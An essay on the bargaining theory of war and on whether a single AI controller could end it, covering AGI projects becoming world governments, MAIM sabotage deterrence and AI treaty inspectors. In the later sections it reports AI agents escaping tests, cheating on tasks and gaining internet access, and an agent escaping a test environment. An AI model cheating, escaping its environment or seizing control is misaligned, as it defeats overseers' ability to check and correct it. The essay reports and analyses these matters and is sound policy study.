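In his example, two players bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If the first player's army were strong enough to win 80 percent of the time, war would be worth $60 to the first player and nothing to the second, and the first would refuse any split that gave it less than $60. Armies therefore affect the settlement even if nobody uses them, so two states at peace can still have good reason to spend heavily on arms.

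Bargaining can fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. If both players are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. They could discover the mistake by comparing what they know, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, most Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its army. Revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

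Bargaining can also fail because nobody can make a strong state keep its promises. Suppose two states divide $100 every year, and each values next year's money at nine-tenths of this year's, so $100 a year forever is worth $1,000 today. A war costs each side $100, and the winner takes the full $100 a year from that year on. The older power would win 70 percent of the time this year but only 30 percent of the time from next year on, because its rival is growing. Fighting now is worth $700 − $100 = $600 to the older power. From next year, war will be worth $300 − $100 = $200 to it, so the rival can avoid war by offering it $20 a year. Even if the rival gives up the whole $100 this year, waiting is worth only $100 + 0.9 × $200 = $280, less than the $600 the older power expects from fighting now.

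The older power and the rising one would both do better with a permanent split of, say, $65 a year for the older power and $35 for the rising one. That is worth $650 and $350, compared with $600 and $200 if they fight now. But the rising state can't bind itself to accept $35 once it is strong enough to demand $80, so the older power attacks. Historians call this preventive war, and A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. A world government, or perhaps an AI system, that could enforce the permanent split would remove the reason to fight.

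A large advantage for whoever strikes first causes similar trouble. If the attacker in the $100 game wins 75 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to each side, and no split gives both of them that much. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused a war, because Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons for years before July 1914. Fearon later found in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) that war was less frequent when attackers had greater advantages. One possible reason is that governments are more careful when a defeat could destroy the state.

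States may also go to war because some prizes are hard to divide. A quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the others, because governments can trade, pay each other or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and some Mafia families shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argues that an indivisible prize is another problem of broken promises. Two evenly matched states could toss a coin for the throne and have the same odds as in a war, without the deaths and destruction, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

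Fearon's model treats each state as one person who bears the losses of war, although he thinks that rulers who shift those losses onto their subjects matter a great deal in practice. The model also can't predict particular wars. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is much like explaining why a coin landed heads. The model is more useful for showing what makes peace easier, such as inspections that reveal each side's strength, prizes that can be shared, and rulers who suffer when they lose.

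### Divided states, one market for ideas

Early modern Europe's rulers often failed to strike such bargains, but they also competed peacefully for scholars. *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (Mokyr 2017) describes a continent that was politically divided but shared one community of scholars, who called it the Republic of Letters. They wrote to one another, judged one another's work and built reputations that brought jobs with princes and universities. In 1666 Louis XIV of France and John II Casimir of Poland both offered posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, a pupil of Galileo, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany made him court mathematician to keep him.

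Scholars got credit for being the first to publish a discovery, so they had a reason to share their results and to attack accepted views. Political division protected them. The Jesuits wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy but couldn't do so north of the Alps. Mokyr recounts in a VoxEU column that after the Church condemned Galileo in 1633, his *Dialogue* reappeared in Strasbourg in 1635 and his *Discorsi* came out in Leiden in 1638. Spinoza's publisher printed the *Tractatus* in Amsterdam but put Hamburg on the title page to mislead the censors.

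Mokyr thinks Europe needed both its political divisions and its shared intellectual community. China had one learned culture but few rival courts, while India had many rival states but, in his view, no intellectual unity. The point about India is open to doubt, since scholars across much of the subcontinent shared Sanskrit or Persian. The evidence on how the European network grew is better. *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West*, by Melillo, Pascali and colleagues, combines scholars' letters from 1600 to 1850 with aristocratic family trees and postal routes. It finds that aristocrats joined the network earlier if they had connections to others who already took part.

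Putting ideas into practice also took people who could build things. Cornelis Drebbel's submarine of the 1620s and Blaise Pascal's calculating machine of 1642 did not catch on, which Mokyr attributes partly to the limits of workmanship and materials. Skills improved as young craftsmen moved from one master to another, and later British mechanics installed machines all over the Continent. Skills spread in these cases through exit and imitation, neither of which required war. Rivalry between states sometimes hindered this. Britain, for example, banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824.

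Rulers also competed for merchants. Traders could choose among routes, which pushed tolls down, according to the Cato Institute's review of Scheidel's book. The review also quotes a footnote in which Scheidel calls competition between states "a euphemism for pointless warfare and consumer-unfriendly protectionism."

### What the armies were for

A scholar can flee to another state only if that state is still independent. Mokyr calls Europe's fragmentation enormously costly but also "indispensable for its intellectual development". The blog post *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017) quotes his view that fairly minor changes to history could have left Europe under a repressive Catholic regime. Leiden survived a Spanish siege in 1574, and the Dutch were still fighting Spain when Galileo's book came out in Leiden. Strasbourg lost its independence to Louis XIV in 1681.

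Armies therefore helped the market for ideas mainly by keeping several states independent. In Tilly's and Hoffman's theories, fighting itself leads to better tax systems or better guns, but Mokyr's mechanism needs only enough defense to make conquest not worth attempting. If both sides know the odds, that may take no fighting. War did create some jobs for scholars, including Galileo, who worked for the Venetian arsenal and designed a compass for gunners, but rulers also wanted physicians, tutors and famous scholars for their courts. Only a small share of scientific progress depended on war if we count just what scientists learned from fighting, but the share is much larger if we include the wars that kept the Dutch independent.

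### The armed peace after 1815

Europe between Napoleon and the First World War is a closer test of whether states can compete with little fighting. By Hoffman's figures, western Europe had 115 years of internal war per century between 1650 and 1815, counting overlapping wars separately, and 26 between 1816 and 1913. Military deaths fell from about 41,000 a year to 9,000. Yet the great powers' military spending, apart from temporary increases during wars, rose more than fivefold over the century.

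Weapons research went on without battles. When the French navy added steam warships in the 1840s, British leaders feared an invasion and began building their own. Both navies soon adopted the screw propeller, which was harder to hit than paddle wheels. The British compared the two in 1845 by setting a screw steamer against a paddle steamer in a tug-of-war. Private inventors and firms also developed weapons to sell to governments, such as Dreyse's breech-loading rifle and Krupp's steel cannon. But France spent only about 6 percent of its defense budget between 1820 and 1864 on new ships, weapons and equipment.

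Hoffman explains the peace after Napoleon by changes in what rulers wanted and what they stood to lose. Earlier kings had fought for glory, religion or trade monopolies, which are hard to share. Once these goals mattered less, diplomats could more easily divide what rulers still competed for. A king who lost a war might now also lose his throne, and ministers had to answer to parliaments. Hoffman therefore added bargaining to his tournament model. In this version, two rulers still arm against each other, but then divide the prize without fighting.

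The British and French fought much more outside Europe. Britain's years at war per century fell by 77 percent after 1815 and France's by 75 percent if colonial wars are excluded, but by only 37 and 45 percent if they are included. The peace in Europe also ended in 1914, after an expensive arms race. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Causes of War* (2005), add the cost of peace to Fearon's reasons for war. If each player in the $100 game had to spend $25 on arms to protect an even split, peace would be worth only $25 to each, and a war that ended the need for arms would be worth $30.

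Trade didn't prevent war either. In 1848 John Stuart Mill wrote that commerce was "rapidly rendering war obsolete" (quoted in *The First Era of Globalization*). But the First World War broke out at a time of unprecedented globalization, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke point out in *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (2014). They also note that Japan, the rising power, attacked the West in 1941, whereas in the usual theory of preventive war the leading power strikes first. They argue that a rising country that depends on imports may attack because it fears a blockade. Trade may therefore make war more attractive to a country that can't count on its supplies, even if it makes war less attractive to countries that can.

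### Why the peace after 1945 lasted

Nuclear weapons, freer trade, more democracies and a ban on conquest could each explain why the great powers have not fought an all-out war since 1945. Because several of these changes came at about the same time, historians can't easily separate their effects.

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that almost any settlement is better. They also favor the defender, because a state that can still strike back after an attack gives its enemy little reason to attack first. This explains the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union well, but it is a poor explanation for why the many states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally also rarely conquered one another.

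The democratic explanation goes back to Kant, who thought citizens would hesitate to start wars because they would have to fight and pay for them. Established democracies have rarely fought each other, but most rich democracies after 1945 were also American allies that feared the same enemy. In the model in *Democracy and International Conflict* (2016), elites give poorer citizens the vote because those citizens pay less of the tax for weapons and so choose to arm more heavily. If that happened often, rivalry may have helped spread democracy, which makes it harder to treat democracy as an independent cause of peace.

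The political scientist Tanisha Fazal emphasizes the norm against conquest, a shared expectation that no state should take another's land by force. She says a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, even though there were only about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Violent deaths have been rare since then. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq held Kuwait for several months in 1990 and 1991 before an American-led coalition drove it out.

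Governments wrote the ban on conquest into the Covenant of the League of Nations and later the UN Charter, and after 1945 the United States was strong enough to help enforce it. Fazal thinks most governments obeyed out of self-interest, since fights over territory had caused so many wars. She also credits nuclear weapons, the balance between the two superpowers and trade, which gave countries access to resources they might once have seized. In *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but that governments went on seizing small, often thinly populated areas where they hoped to avoid a war. He attributes this change more to governments' growing fear of war than to the norm against conquest.

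States still disappear, but *what's the difference?* (2022), a blog post that reprints a Vox article, quotes Fazal's finding that voluntary unions and break-ups now far outnumber the violent deaths of states. In East Germany, for example, around three million people left before the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961, and in 1990 the remaining citizens elected a parliament that voted to join West Germany. This badly governed state disappeared because its people could compare it with its neighbor, then leave or adopt the neighbor's system, though the outcome also depended on the Soviet government's decision not to send in troops.

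### What happens to weak states

Without the threat of conquest, a bad government has one less reason to improve. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that fixed borders let the rulers of weak states neglect their defenses and the institutions that go with them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could focus on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to hold his borders. The sociologist Ann Hironaka has also found that when governments can't take a neighbor's territory, they sometimes prolong its civil war, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s.

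Exit puts little pressure on such rulers. Mobutu lived off copper exports and foreign aid, so he lost little when a taxpayer fled. Imitation has worked much better where governments wanted growth. China began opening special economic zones next to Hong Kong in 1980 and copied much from its richer neighbors. South Korea and Taiwan also caught up without conquering anyone, but both faced enemies who threatened their existence. Their success therefore does not show that imitation works as well when a ruler feels safe.

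There is little reason to think conquest would have given Zaire a capable government. Rwanda, Uganda and local rebels overthrew Mobutu in 1997, but a second, larger war followed, involving several neighbors, and the country still did not get one. Estimates of that war's deaths run from under a million to more than five million, mostly from hunger and disease. Schönholzer and Weese found that even in Europe, captured cities gained little in most regions. Fixed borders do some harm by ending this kind of selection among states, but for most people in weak states that harm is probably smaller than the harm from the wars that selection would need.

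### Rivals under common rules

The European Union is the most ambitious attempt to stop states from fighting while keeping them separate. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. This eased two of Fearon's problems, since each government could see what the others were producing and none could easily arm in secret. A common court now settles many disputes. Workers, firms and money can move between members, and governments compete for them through taxes and regulation. Britain left in 2020 after a referendum, and no member used force to stop it.

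Members of the European Union have never gone to war with one another while in the Union. They were also democracies with growing trade, and most had American protection, so the peace can't be credited to common institutions alone. The more governments harmonize their laws, the fewer alternatives they can copy from one another. Still, the Union shows that neighbors with a terrible history of war can share a court and a market for decades without becoming one state.

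### Conquest since 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Fazal warned that the norm against conquest might not survive if the world let Russia absorb the country. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), she describes the norm as already crumbling. The war is unusual because Russia tried to take a whole state, but she worries most about what follows if Russia keeps part of Ukraine and other governments recognize the gain. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi also sees conflicts over territory becoming more common.

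NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* lists the eight conflicts between states that researchers in Uppsala counted in 2025. They include the war in Ukraine and fighting between India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. Few of the eight were attempts at conquest, but Rustad (2026) finds in *Conflict trends* that several dormant border disputes have turned violent. The Uppsala researchers connect the rise in conflict to the United States turning against the international order it built. One of them, Therése Pettersson, cautions that the data can't establish a direct causal link and that the increase began before the present US government took office.

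These wars weaken some explanations of peace more than others. Trade did little to restrain Russia, which was the European Union's largest gas supplier in 2021. The norm did not stop it either, although many governments condemned the invasion, imposed sanctions and sent weapons. None of the eight conflicts was between two established democracies. The nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with each other, but India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in 2025. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. Fazal points out that the world did not unite to expel Russia from Ukraine as it had expelled Iraq from Kuwait, and that Russia is far stronger than Iraq was and has a nuclear arsenal.

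Both of Fearon's main obstacles appear in the war in Ukraine. President Putin seems to have badly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised in return to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, so a Ukrainian government has good reason to doubt any settlement that depends on Russia keeping its word.

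Some of the public may still care about the norm against conquest. In *Contemplating Conquest*, Cavari, Efrat and Yair surveyed Israelis about the Syrian territory that Israel seized in December 2024. Respondents supported military control of the land more than civilian settlement or annexation. But a government that expects its neighbors to respect a border only while soldiers guard it will pay for more soldiers. Poland, the Baltic states and Germany have sharply raised their defense budgets since 2022. They are competing with Russia without fighting it, but their spending is closer to that of the nineteenth century's armed peace.

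## Would a single AI controller end war?

Eastern European governments are paying for more soldiers because nobody can make Russia keep its promises. A single AI controller could enforce those promises, since no rival could challenge it. Bostrom argues that any singleton, whether a world republic or a machine, can solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers may never solve. He lists arms races first and notes that they are costly even without a war.

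A single AI controller could save states a lot of money. They spent nearly 2.9 trillion dollars on their armed forces in 2025, in large part because other states did too. In the example with Richardson's equations, a controller that both states trusted to stop an attack could save them 180 of the 200 they spent each year. The controller would need some force of its own to keep anyone from rearming, but it would have no rival to match.

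Bostrom also worries about a race to colonize space, in which rivals would use up much of what they were racing to get. He doesn't think a singleton would have to run everything. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, in a way people would hardly notice from day to day.

### Causes of war it could remove

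All of Fearon's reasons for war depend on states having no authority above them. If a controller could inspect both armies, neither side would gain by bluffing. A declining power could accept a permanent settlement because the controller would make its rival keep to it. If two claimants tossed a coin for a throne, the loser would have to accept the result. Even if rulers stayed as vain and greedy as before, they could no longer start a war.

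An AI controller that only ended wars between states would not have prevented close to 150,000 of the roughly 244,600 deaths from organized violence in 2025. A stronger controller could also disarm militias and protect cities such as El Fasher. It would then be using force inside countries, and how many people it saved would depend on how it used that force.

### Violence it could keep or make worse

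The people who run the world government, or the AI itself, might kill their own subjects. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodia's population. The killing ended when Vietnam invaded, but under a single controller there would be no other state to intervene.

An AI could also make repression easier. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to shoot. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. Machines that obeyed every order would remove this check. Few people might die under such a ruler because nobody would dare to resist, so a low death toll wouldn't prove that the ruler was good.

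If a group commands the AI controller, the group can split, as Rome's armies did over who should be emperor. Even if the AI lasts indefinitely, the people authorized to change its instructions will die, and their authority would be worth more than any throne. In Hoffman's tournament model, the ruler with three times his rival's costs stayed out of a war over a prize of 100, but he would fight over a prize of 1,000. Control of the whole world might likewise tempt even a weak faction to try a coup, although the factions would probably compete for passwords and committee votes before they fought over territory.

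A single AI controller might also split into factions. It would probably consist of a very large number of copies running at once, with different tasks and different information. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, describes groups of AI agents that escaped their tests at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet, but they also argued, put pressure on one another and chose leaders. The account is brief, its writers have long warned about AI, and none of these agents governed anything. Still, it suggests that agents from the same company can have politics among themselves. If factions of a world controller fought each other, they would have the only serious weapons left.

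### An emperor without generals

The history of empires gives reason to expect conflict inside a unified world, but an AI wouldn't face some of the problems that caused it. A Roman emperor could wait weeks for news from the frontier, so he had to give generals large armies and hope they stayed loyal. The Tang general An Lushan used such an army to rebel against the dynasty. An AI could command distant forces through copies of itself and hear from them within seconds.

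Distance also made large empires expensive. In the example from Ko and colleagues' model, an empire with an enemy at each end couldn't afford the army it needed, because armies lost strength on the way to the frontier. If armies kept their strength over distance, one army could guard both ends, and the empire would spend half as much as two separate states. Kant's claim that laws lose force as a government's reach grows was reasonable when orders traveled by horse, but it is much weaker if officials are copies of the ruler.

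A region under one AI would therefore probably rebel or break up less often than Rome and China did. Bad government may also last longer under an AI. Most of Rome's worst emperors ruled for only a few years, while Bostrom thinks a singleton could be stable forever if surveillance and mind control prevented any challenge from within.

Copies of one AI would share any flaw in its reasoning, so they are more likely than generals to all make the same mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Another officer might have judged differently. Such differences were dangerous, but they also meant that an officer at one post could correct a bad judgment made at another.

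### How the first project could end up ruling

A single controller could emerge without anyone setting out to conquer the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organization Forethought, explains how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a world government by default. AGI usually means AI that can do most valuable mental work at least as well as people.

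Someone in the project has to decide what the AI should obey. The obvious choice is the project's board, which would settle unclear cases and could change the rules, so it would also control any systems the AI built. If AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project could choose whether to share its power.

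Forethought treats this as a possibility worth taking seriously and holds its recommendations weakly. Much depends on whether progress is fast, lasts long and stays inside one project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government could seize it. Other states could threaten a government's project with war, or with cutting off chipmaking equipment, until it shared the technology. A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten.

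The note favors such a coalition, made up of democracies. Its members would have fixed votes, weighted by size, because otherwise a country that could multiply its digital citizens would win every election. The first arrangement would be temporary, as it was when countries founded the satellite organization Intelsat in 1964. Making it temporary seems wise, though renegotiation would be an obvious moment for the coalition to split.

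Countries outside the project would have good reason to fear it. Forethought warns that they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's facilities. It therefore wants them to receive large benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty is safe. Forethought's preference for democracies makes this harder, because China and Russia, which both have nuclear weapons, would probably be among the countries left out.

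### Why others might strike first

Assurances from a rising power are hard to trust because it could break them once it is stronger. In the example of the yearly $100, fighting now was worth $600 to the declining state. If its rival will be unbeatable next year, the declining state will keep the peace only if it expects at least $60 a year forever, and the rival could stop paying at any time. If war would destroy $2,000 on each side, as a nuclear war might, the declining state would be better off accepting almost any terms than fighting. But it could also threaten such a war to stop the project, and each government might expect the other to back down.

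In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about what makes the race most dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks it is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She argues that a fast and open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, thinks the problem is speed, because racing companies and countries neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but rivals in a hurry have strong reasons to hide what they know.

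Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that AGI would let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or keep its systems off networks. If he is right, no country could take over the world by force, and other countries would have little need to strike first. Otherwise, a single controller becomes possible, and its rivals might attack in desperation to prevent it.

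The worst case would be if Fearon is right but leaders don't believe him. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses that governments act on what they expect a technology to do. A state might start a war to prevent a disarming attack that was never possible. Mueller suggests protecting AI facilities so that attacks would fail, threatening retaliation, or offering rivals a share in the technology. It is hard to threaten retaliation for cyberattacks and sabotage because the victim may not know who was responsible.

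Even a reliable peace might take a long time to make up for the risk that establishing a controller would cause a war. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill five billion people and that, without a controller, its probability is 5 percent per century. The expected loss is then 250 million lives a century. If an attempt to establish a controller had a 10 percent chance of causing the same war and would otherwise end the danger, the expected loss from the attempt would be 500 million lives, and the peace would take about two centuries to make up for it. If the chance were only 1 percent, it would take 20 years. Nobody knows these probabilities, but a peaceful transition clearly matters much more than a quick one.

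### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a way for rivals to prevent a takeover without a world war. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, others would sabotage its project, and fear of this would keep everyone from trying. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible escalating steps, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centers or chip factories.

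Nuclear deterrence threatens a country with destruction after it attacks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAIM relies on stopping a rival before it succeeds, so governments need to know how far the rival has come. Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't detect that researchers inside it have found a better way to train a model. A government could therefore attack a project that was no threat, or wait so long that it may no longer be able to respond.

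*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, says deterrence needs a point in AI development that others can detect and at which an attack would prevent superintelligence. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is pessimistic about the whole scheme. Past sabotage gives the doubters some support. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

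Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that any superpower would act to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage, so states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They add that clearer rules could make threats of sabotage less dangerous. This is a good argument for agreeing on the rules early, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. Even if they did, the result would still be a hostile balance between armed states.

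### A balance among many AIs

A single controller will emerge by force only if one project gets far enough ahead. If AI capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead of the rest, it is stronger than each of them by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If AI capability doubles every twelve months, a project with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Capability doesn't convert directly into military strength, so these figures only show how much depends on the speed of progress. Building each new generation of AI has tended to take months, and self-improvement could run into diminishing returns or a shortage of chips and electricity. The leader would also have to turn its advantage into control before the others caught up.

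A leader's rivals can combine against it. A leader 1.4 times as strong as each of four rivals would beat any one of them but lose to all four together. European states formed such alliances against Louis XIV and Napoleon, and a group of AIs or AI-armed governments could do the same. Copies of an AI might coordinate better than large human organizations, which would help a leader grow, but AIs might also be better at forming alliances against it.

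A balance of power among several AIs would let people learn from failures. If the first powerful AI turned out to have bad goals, others might contain it, provided defense was at least as easy as attack. The makers of a single controller would have to get its goals right the first time. Measures that stop a dangerous AI from taking over would also stop a well-behaved one from becoming the peacekeeper.

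But the alliances that kept Europe divided did so by fighting wars, and the Napoleonic Wars alone killed millions of people. Competition among AIs could also select for the wrong things. An AI that put all its resources into growing would tend to overtake one that spent some of them on people's welfare, much as steppe armies won because of their horses rather than because they governed well.

### Is one ruler inevitable?

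Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not. He points to the growth of political units from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. People who agree often argue that without unity, hostile powers would have to go on pointing ever more powerful weapons at one another forever, and that it seems hard to believe none of them would ever win.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell accepted a similar argument in 1950. He predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century either human life would have ended, humanity would have returned to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would hold a monopoly on the major weapons. The century ended with about 190 states, several of them nuclear powers, and no third world war. Both superpowers came to see nuclear war as unwinnable,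 and in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

One failed prediction doesn't refute the argument. Russell may have been right about the danger, and the world may have been lucky, for example in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But his prediction shows how easily a careful thinker can mistake the options he can imagine for the only ones. A world with one ruler is easier to picture than one in which many states coexist imperfectly, so it may seem more likely than it is.

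The historical trend is also less clear than Bostrom's list suggests, because the break-up of empires after the nineteenth century left the world with many more states. International organizations have grown, but states can leave most of them, as Britain left the European Union.

### Treaties with AI inspectors

AI might also help states keep the peace without a single ruler. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how the AI race might end, includes a scenario in which the leading countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage until they sign a treaty. AIs that each side can verify then enforce the treaty, and no country can take over a large part of the others. The essay puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at three in four if the leading project seeks a shared outcome and one in four if it seeks to dominate. These are one writer's guesses, based on the view that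 a race for dominance leaves less time for safety and makes an attack by rivals more likely.

Arms control often fails because inspectors learn too much. Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia, when it couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether a country was complying and then delete what it had seen. But each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector, which is hard while nobody can reliably predict what a complex AI model will do.

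In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that AI is especially difficult to inspect because civilian and military systems are often the same, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would give military AI recognizable features, such as special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and rich markets. This could work among the members, but a state planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to leave the watermark off.

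A treaty also needs a way to stop a country from leaving. If the AIs that enforce it are weak, a strong state can expel them and rearm. If they are strong enough to prevent this, no state can resist them, and together they are close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. He allowed for a singleton of this kind, since he thought even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else could count as one.

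Unlike a world ruler, the AIs might be allowed only two tasks, to stop countries from invading each other and to stop anyone from building more powerful AI or weapons. People would need to trust them much less than they would need to trust a superintelligence that shaped the whole future, and states could still compete in everything else. The hard question is whether AIs with that much force would keep to these two tasks, and no government has ever been able to test this.

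### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began arguing in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the consensus was that this was inevitable, not that it was good. Ball (2026) made the same case in *The Silent Consensus*, presenting it as his own view rather than OpenAI's.

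Some people think a single AI controller would be good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander as saying he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people built one and satisfied themselves that it shared their values. Teslo asks how anyone could be satisfied of that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

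Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. They compare the choice to self-driving cars, arguing that once an AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to let it decide leads to more deaths. The same argument would apply to an AI that was better than people at preventing wars.

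Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM paper and now leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Elon Musk has long expected people to become something like pets to a superintelligence.

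Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Applied to war, this principle rules out a peace that people have not chosen. He distinguished governing a society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks more independence for AI would often save lives. He also favors limits on AI that builds more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

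*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports the CEO's complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" earlier that month. Axios stood by its reporting.

Others disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with what Amodei had said in public for years. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders contradict it. Mowshowitz objects more to the companies rejecting a handover without having a better plan. The only alternative he knows that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence.

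Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks holds in most of life but blurs in war. Shooting down a missile is a task, while deciding whether to retaliate is closer to governing. If one country lets machines decide whether to retaliate because they are faster, its rivals will feel pressure to do the same. Competition could then lead states to hand over their most important decisions one at a time, without anyone having chosen a single AI controller.

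On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition between companies as a protection against concentrated power, but Altman and Brockman also want common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They said OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit or specify who would check that companies obeyed. It also doesn't specify what would happen to a company that disobeyed, and a company that broke the limit in secret would gain the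 lead that the others had given up.

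## Would the end of war be worth the lost competition?

Altman and Brockman see competition between companies as a protection against concentrated power. Bostrom makes a similar point about states. If a country goes bad, its neighbors may overtake it, intervene or take in its people, but a bad singleton would have no neighbors.

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies under its rule. Regions could then try different laws, and people could move to the ones they preferred. But this only helps if the singleton is already good. A bad one could shut down any region whose success made its own rule look bad, and even a good one might never let a region try living without it.

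Two rival systems might be enough to restore some of the protection. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of becoming unbeatable. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share would give each of them 5,000. Both should want the deal as long as neither knows who would win. The deal would also let everyone else keep comparing the two systems.

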